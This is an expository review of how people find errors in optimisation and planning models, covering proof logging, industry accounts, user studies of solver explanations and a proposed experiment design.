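Some solvers can now prove that they made no mistake. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) explains the technique, called *proof logging*, in which the solver writes out a proof along with its answer and a separate program, the proof checker, verifies the proof. For the diet with the typing error, the checker would still accept a proof that no ration costs less than 5,250, because the proof is based on the 35 g that was entered.

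Proof logging does catch errors. In tests reported in *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025), it revealed that Gurobi had wrongly reported an optimum nine times, on four problems. A version of SCIP that calculates without rounding gave four wrong results. Errors were rare, since the tests covered hundreds of problems, but without the proofs nobody would have had a reason to doubt these wrong results.

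Writing the proofs added 10.7% to the median running time, but checking a proof typically took almost six times as long as solving the problem with proof logging switched on. Of the 741 problems solved with logging, the checker verified 712 within its ten-hour limit.

The technique is more widely available for some kinds of problem than for others. *The Refutation Gap* (2026) reports that the main competition for SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true, has required proofs for about a decade. For integer programs, *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* describes an option to write a certificate, and mathematicians have formally verified one of the programs that can check it. For automated planning, *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the standard search algorithm A* that produces proofs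 that its plans are optimal.

A certificate applies to the problem as the solver received it. If the software that prepares the problem drops a constraint, or someone mistypes a requirement, the proof will be valid for the wrong problem.

### How planners notice faults at work

In one account from industry, explanations helped people find mistaken constraints. DeJans (2026), in *The Fifth Column*, describes a large manufacturer whose planners had always reconciled their spreadsheets by hand. When he put their rules into one model, it had no solution. The solver returned three constraints: at least 600 units of one product, at most 40% of the plant's output for any product, and a plant capacity of 1,000 units. These cannot all hold, because 40% of 1,000 is 400. The planner responsible for the 600-unit minimum then said that some of the orders could perhaps wait a month.

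DeJans next let the model break each protected rule for a penalty, which showed how much the rules cost the company. One rule, a minimum purchase that the company had negotiated three years earlier and never revisited, was costing hundreds of thousands of dollars in every planning cycle. "I had no idea that constraint was costing us that much," the procurement manager said, and removed it the same afternoon.

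The planners found a fault in the objective from the plans alone, without any explanation. The model maximised profit, but its plans moved production sharply from month to month, and the planners objected that nobody can run a plant that way. DeJans added a second objective that favoured steady output among plans with nearly the highest profit.

He reports almost $400 million in extra profit over two years. That figure covers the whole change from spreadsheets to optimisation, so it is weak evidence about the explanations. He now works for Gurobi, which sells solvers, and the account has no comparison group. The procurement manager's case is still clear, because the manager knew the history of the contract and needed only the price to see that it mattered.

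People usually correct the solution and leave the model as it is. Bouscary, Molinaro and colleagues (2026), in *TACIT*, try to work back from such corrections to the fault. In their toy example, a factory makes x motors and assembles y machines, each of which needs one motor:

- maximise 2x + 5y
- subject to 2x + 3y ≤ 10 and x + y ≤ 4, in whole numbers.

The modeller forgot the rule that ties machines to motors, so the model recommends three machines and no motors. Any planner would see that this is absurd and might change it to two of each. That correction is consistent with the missing rule, x ≥ y, where x is the number of motors and y the number of machines. But it is equally consistent with a limit of two machines or an objective of 3x + 4y, so a single corrected solution isn't enough to tell which of the three the model needs.

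One program has a language model propose plausible repairs to an optimisation model, then uses optimisation to test them against people's past corrections. It recovered the right model in 30 of 38 test cases, while the best alternative did so in 23. Most of the tests assume that people's corrections are optimal under the true model, but a planner rearranging a schedule by hand may well miss the optimum. The approach's advantage over every method that explains solutions is that it requires nothing from people beyond the corrections they already make.

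### The trial at Terranova

Leigh and colleagues tested their workforce tool on 28 Terranova employees. The employees had to repair schedules that broke a rule or could be improved, and in most cases also give the highest cost of any operator. Each person answered two sets of seven questions, one by hand and the other with the tool. Two of the four groups finished the set they did by hand before they saw the tool, and the other two alternated.

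With the tool, 74% of answers were correct, compared with 54% by hand. The median time per question fell from 368 seconds to 71. The participants worked in the industry, which is rare in this literature.

It is harder to tell whether the explanations caused these results, because no group had the tool without them. The tool also listed possible changes, recalculated the costs and drew charts of the operators' travel and working time. Someone with a list of improving moves will repair a schedule faster than someone with pencil and paper, even if the list gives no reasons for the moves.

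The tool's checks also determined which schedules counted as correct. People working with the tool could see whether their schedule passed, but people working by hand could not. The checks cover only moves and swaps, so a schedule can pass them and still be far from optimal.

One of the sample questions shows why independent grading matters. Operator 1 has a job at (5, 5), and operator 2 has jobs at (0, 7), (3, 2) and (6, 2), in that order. Both operators start and end at (0, 0), so operator 2 has the longer route, at 22.2. The paper lists moving the job at (0, 7) to operator 1 as a correct answer, which shortens the longest route to 19.5. Moving the job at (6, 2) instead would shorten it to 16.6. Unless the jobs had working times that the paper doesn't print, its model answer is not the best one.

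The significance test treats 608 answers as independent. Twenty-eight people with fourteen questions each can submit at most 392 schedules, so the 608 must count a schedule and its cost as two answers. But someone with the wrong schedule will usually have the wrong cost too, and answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. A gap of 20 percentage points may well remain significant in a proper analysis, but the reported probability of less than 1 in 10,000 is too low. Practice may also account for part of the gain in the two groups that worked by hand first.

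For finding errors, the exceptions are more informative than the averages. Tool users did no better than people working by hand on two questions:

- In one, they had to pick the best of three finished schedules. This is the question most like checking a solver's output.
- In the other, a job needed two instruments that belonged to different operators. The tool kept suggesting that someone move the job, which could not help, because either operator would lack one of the instruments. The answer was to move an instrument first. Only 29% of respondents got it right, the lowest share in the study.

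The explanation in the instrument question was true each time, since the job did lack an instrument, but it drew attention to the job when the fault was in the allocation of instruments. On another question, the tool recommended a suboptimal schedule, and every respondent gave an answer that met the tool's standard.

All the faults in this trial were in the schedules. Nobody had to find a wrong distance, a missing rule or a badly chosen weight. Everyone also knew in advance that the schedule needed improving.

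### Other studies of explained plans

Most other studies ask how people feel about a solution. Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, gave 207 computer science students solutions that were bad for them, such as one where a shared store had no room for their things. Their method, CMAoE, forces the student's request into the solution and lists what others would lose. For instance, Alice's bed, worth 2 to her, would replace Bob's, worth 4 to him. A control group read only "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated".

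On a five-point scale, the students' wish to complain about the store fell from 4.32 to 4.11 after the apology and to 2.97 after the full explanation. Their satisfaction rose but stayed low. In a second study, with 40 people, CMAoE reduced the wish to complain about the store more than counterfactual explanations did, but the two did equally well for a wedding seating plan.

Whether this is good depends on the solution. All the solutions in the study were optimal for their models, so the complaints would have been pointless. If Bob's 4 had been a typing error, Alice's complaint might have been the only way to discover it.

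*CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is the best test so far of how well people find errors in a model. It used CMAoE as its baseline and had 22 participants check plans for a team of four rescue vehicles with seven tasks. Two of the six scenarios had no faults in the data, and the other four had five planted faults each, in the vehicles' abilities, their speeds or the requirements of the tasks. Participants first judged whether the plan was sound. If they suspected a fault, they could ask why a vehicle was not doing a certain task, read the explanation, and correct the data.

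Half of the participants used CMAoE, and the others used a new method that also prints the data behind each difference. When the ambulance's speed was wrong, CMAoE reported that the participant's alternative would take about 17 minutes longer and listed the tasks that would speed up or slow down. The new method also showed that the ambulance travels at 40 metres per second (144 km/h) and the dump truck at 4, so a reader who knows that ambulances don't drive that fast can spot the error.

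| | CMAoE | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the plan correctly before any explanation | 69.7% | 77.3% |
| Planted faults corrected | 29.5% | 62.7% |
| Unnecessary corrections, on average | 5.24 | 1.33 |
| Judged correctly at the end whether faults remained | 22.7% | 18.2% |

The large improvement in corrections came from faults in abilities and requirements, which only the new method displays. The two methods did about equally well on faults in speeds. This is the clearest evidence that an explanation should print the numbers it relies on.

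The other rows are less encouraging. At the start, people could barely tell good plans from bad ones, since calling every plan faulty would have been right in four of the six scenarios (67%). At the end, they were usually wrong about whether any faults remained. With CMAoE, every scenario ended with at least one fault left, so each wrong verdict there meant declaring a faulty model correct. People using the new method removed twice as many faults but were just as overconfident. The study had only eleven people per group. Nobody worked without explanations, so both methods may help, or CMAoE may do harm.

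*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) reports a more favourable result for a simpler task. People with a floor map that might be out of date watched a robot move through a building, and could ask for explanations that revealed differences from the true map. Most of them correctly judged whether the robot's plan was valid and optimal. However, these explanations were based on the true map, whereas an explanation of a faulty optimisation model has no correct model to draw on.

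Better wording seems to affect opinions more than results. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 people planned a family's afternoon, with 19 goals that could not all be met. One group got explanations of the conflicts from fixed templates, and the other could question a language model that had access to the same conflicts. The language model group found the explanations significantly more helpful. Their plans averaged 20.8 points out of a possible 27, and the template group's averaged 20.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a sample of 100 questions, the language model interpreted 91 correctly.

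People's preferences also don't settle how long an explanation should be, because they differ between studies. In a meeting-scheduling study in *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants clearly preferred shorter explanations. The students in Zehtabi and colleagues' study preferred more detailed ones, at least for routes and seating plans. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied a method for tuning settings by trial and found that explanations in any format made the task feel less demanding. The task may feel less demanding because people understand more, or because they have stopped checking.

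### When an explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing

People who follow wrong advice because they trust its source are *over-relying* on it. Several recent studies, all outside scheduling and planning, tested whether explanations prevent this.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed good advice or rejected bad advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from cases where the advice was good. Explanations made people more inclined to agree with the advice, but did not help them recognise when it was wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, which is no real difference.

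Whether an explanation helps people find errors depends on its form and on the reader's experience with AI. According to *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without experience of AI who disagreed with a wrong suggestion switched to it in 73.3% of cases when it came with a text explanation. Experienced people switched in 36.9% of cases with a text explanation and 59.0% with a bar chart. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a critique of the field, cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contained.

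In the fact-checking study *Show me the evidence* (2026), however, people accepted wrong verdicts no more often when they saw explanations that quoted the relevant evidence than when they saw no explanation. Earlier studies of the same task had found that fluent summaries could mislead people. The paper's suggested explanation is that people can spot a flaw more easily when they see the evidence.

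If this carries over to optimisation, plain explanations that include numbers are preferable. "This ration is the most economical way to meet everyone's nutritional needs" is fluent, but it is false if someone mistyped the fat requirement. "The ration must contain 35 g of fat, and wheat is the cheapest source" gives the reader a figure to dispute. Schneider and colleagues' results on corrections also support this, but their participants' final verdicts suggest that seeing the numbers may not cure overconfidence.

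### A test that could settle the question

Aydın, Birbil and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Optimization*, argue that researchers should not rely on ratings alone, and should observe what people do in realistic settings, such as how long they take and what they revise. For finding errors, an experiment could look like this:

1. **Cases.** Take a real task and people who know it. Prepare about twenty solved cases, and plant one fault in each of ten, covering every kind in the table of faults. Leave the other ten sound.
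2. **Groups.** Give one group the solution alone, a second the full tool with its charts and suggestions but no explanations, and a third the same tool with explanations.
3. **Task.** Ask whether anything is wrong, where, and how sure the person is. Do not reveal how many cases are faulty.
4. **Grading.** Compare the answers with the list of planted faults, which people outside the tool's development team should hold. The tool should have no part in it.
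5. **Counts.** Report misses (faults that people passed) and false alarms (sound cases that they rejected) separately.
6. **Analysis.** Calculate one score per person before comparing the groups.

Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the explanations, which the Terranova trial could not do. *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) used a similar control. In that study, 49 people judged whether a robot's plan fitted a given set of preferences, and 50 others did so with the same information plus explanations. A fourth group could get empty explanations, to test whether their mere presence has an effect. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) included such a group, whose average error in the final part was 3.05, compared with 2.87 for people without explanations and 2.52 for those with useful ones.

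Misses and false alarms need separate counts because a tool can reduce one by increasing the other. Suppose the results were these:

| | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Tool without explanations | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Tool with explanations | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

People found more faults with explanations, but they also raised more false alarms, which matters because most real plans are sound. If 20 plans in 1,000 had a fault, people with explanations would catch 16 of them and raise 588 false alarms, while people without would catch 12 and raise 98. A planning department that had to investigate 604 alarms to find 16 faults would soon ignore the alarms.

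The experiment would have to be larger than most so far. If scores have a standard deviation of about 20 percentage points, it takes about 63 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points. With eleven per group, as in the rescue study, the true difference would have to be about 24 points to have the same chance of being detected.

The results should also be reported separately for each fault, since an average could hide that explanations help people find some faults but not others. The two typing errors in the diet example would be good test cases. When 35 g is typed instead of 3.5 g, the list of binding constraints includes fat, so people given explanations should find the mistake more often than people without them. When 3.5 g is typed instead of 35 g, the list leaves fat out, and people given explanations should do no better.
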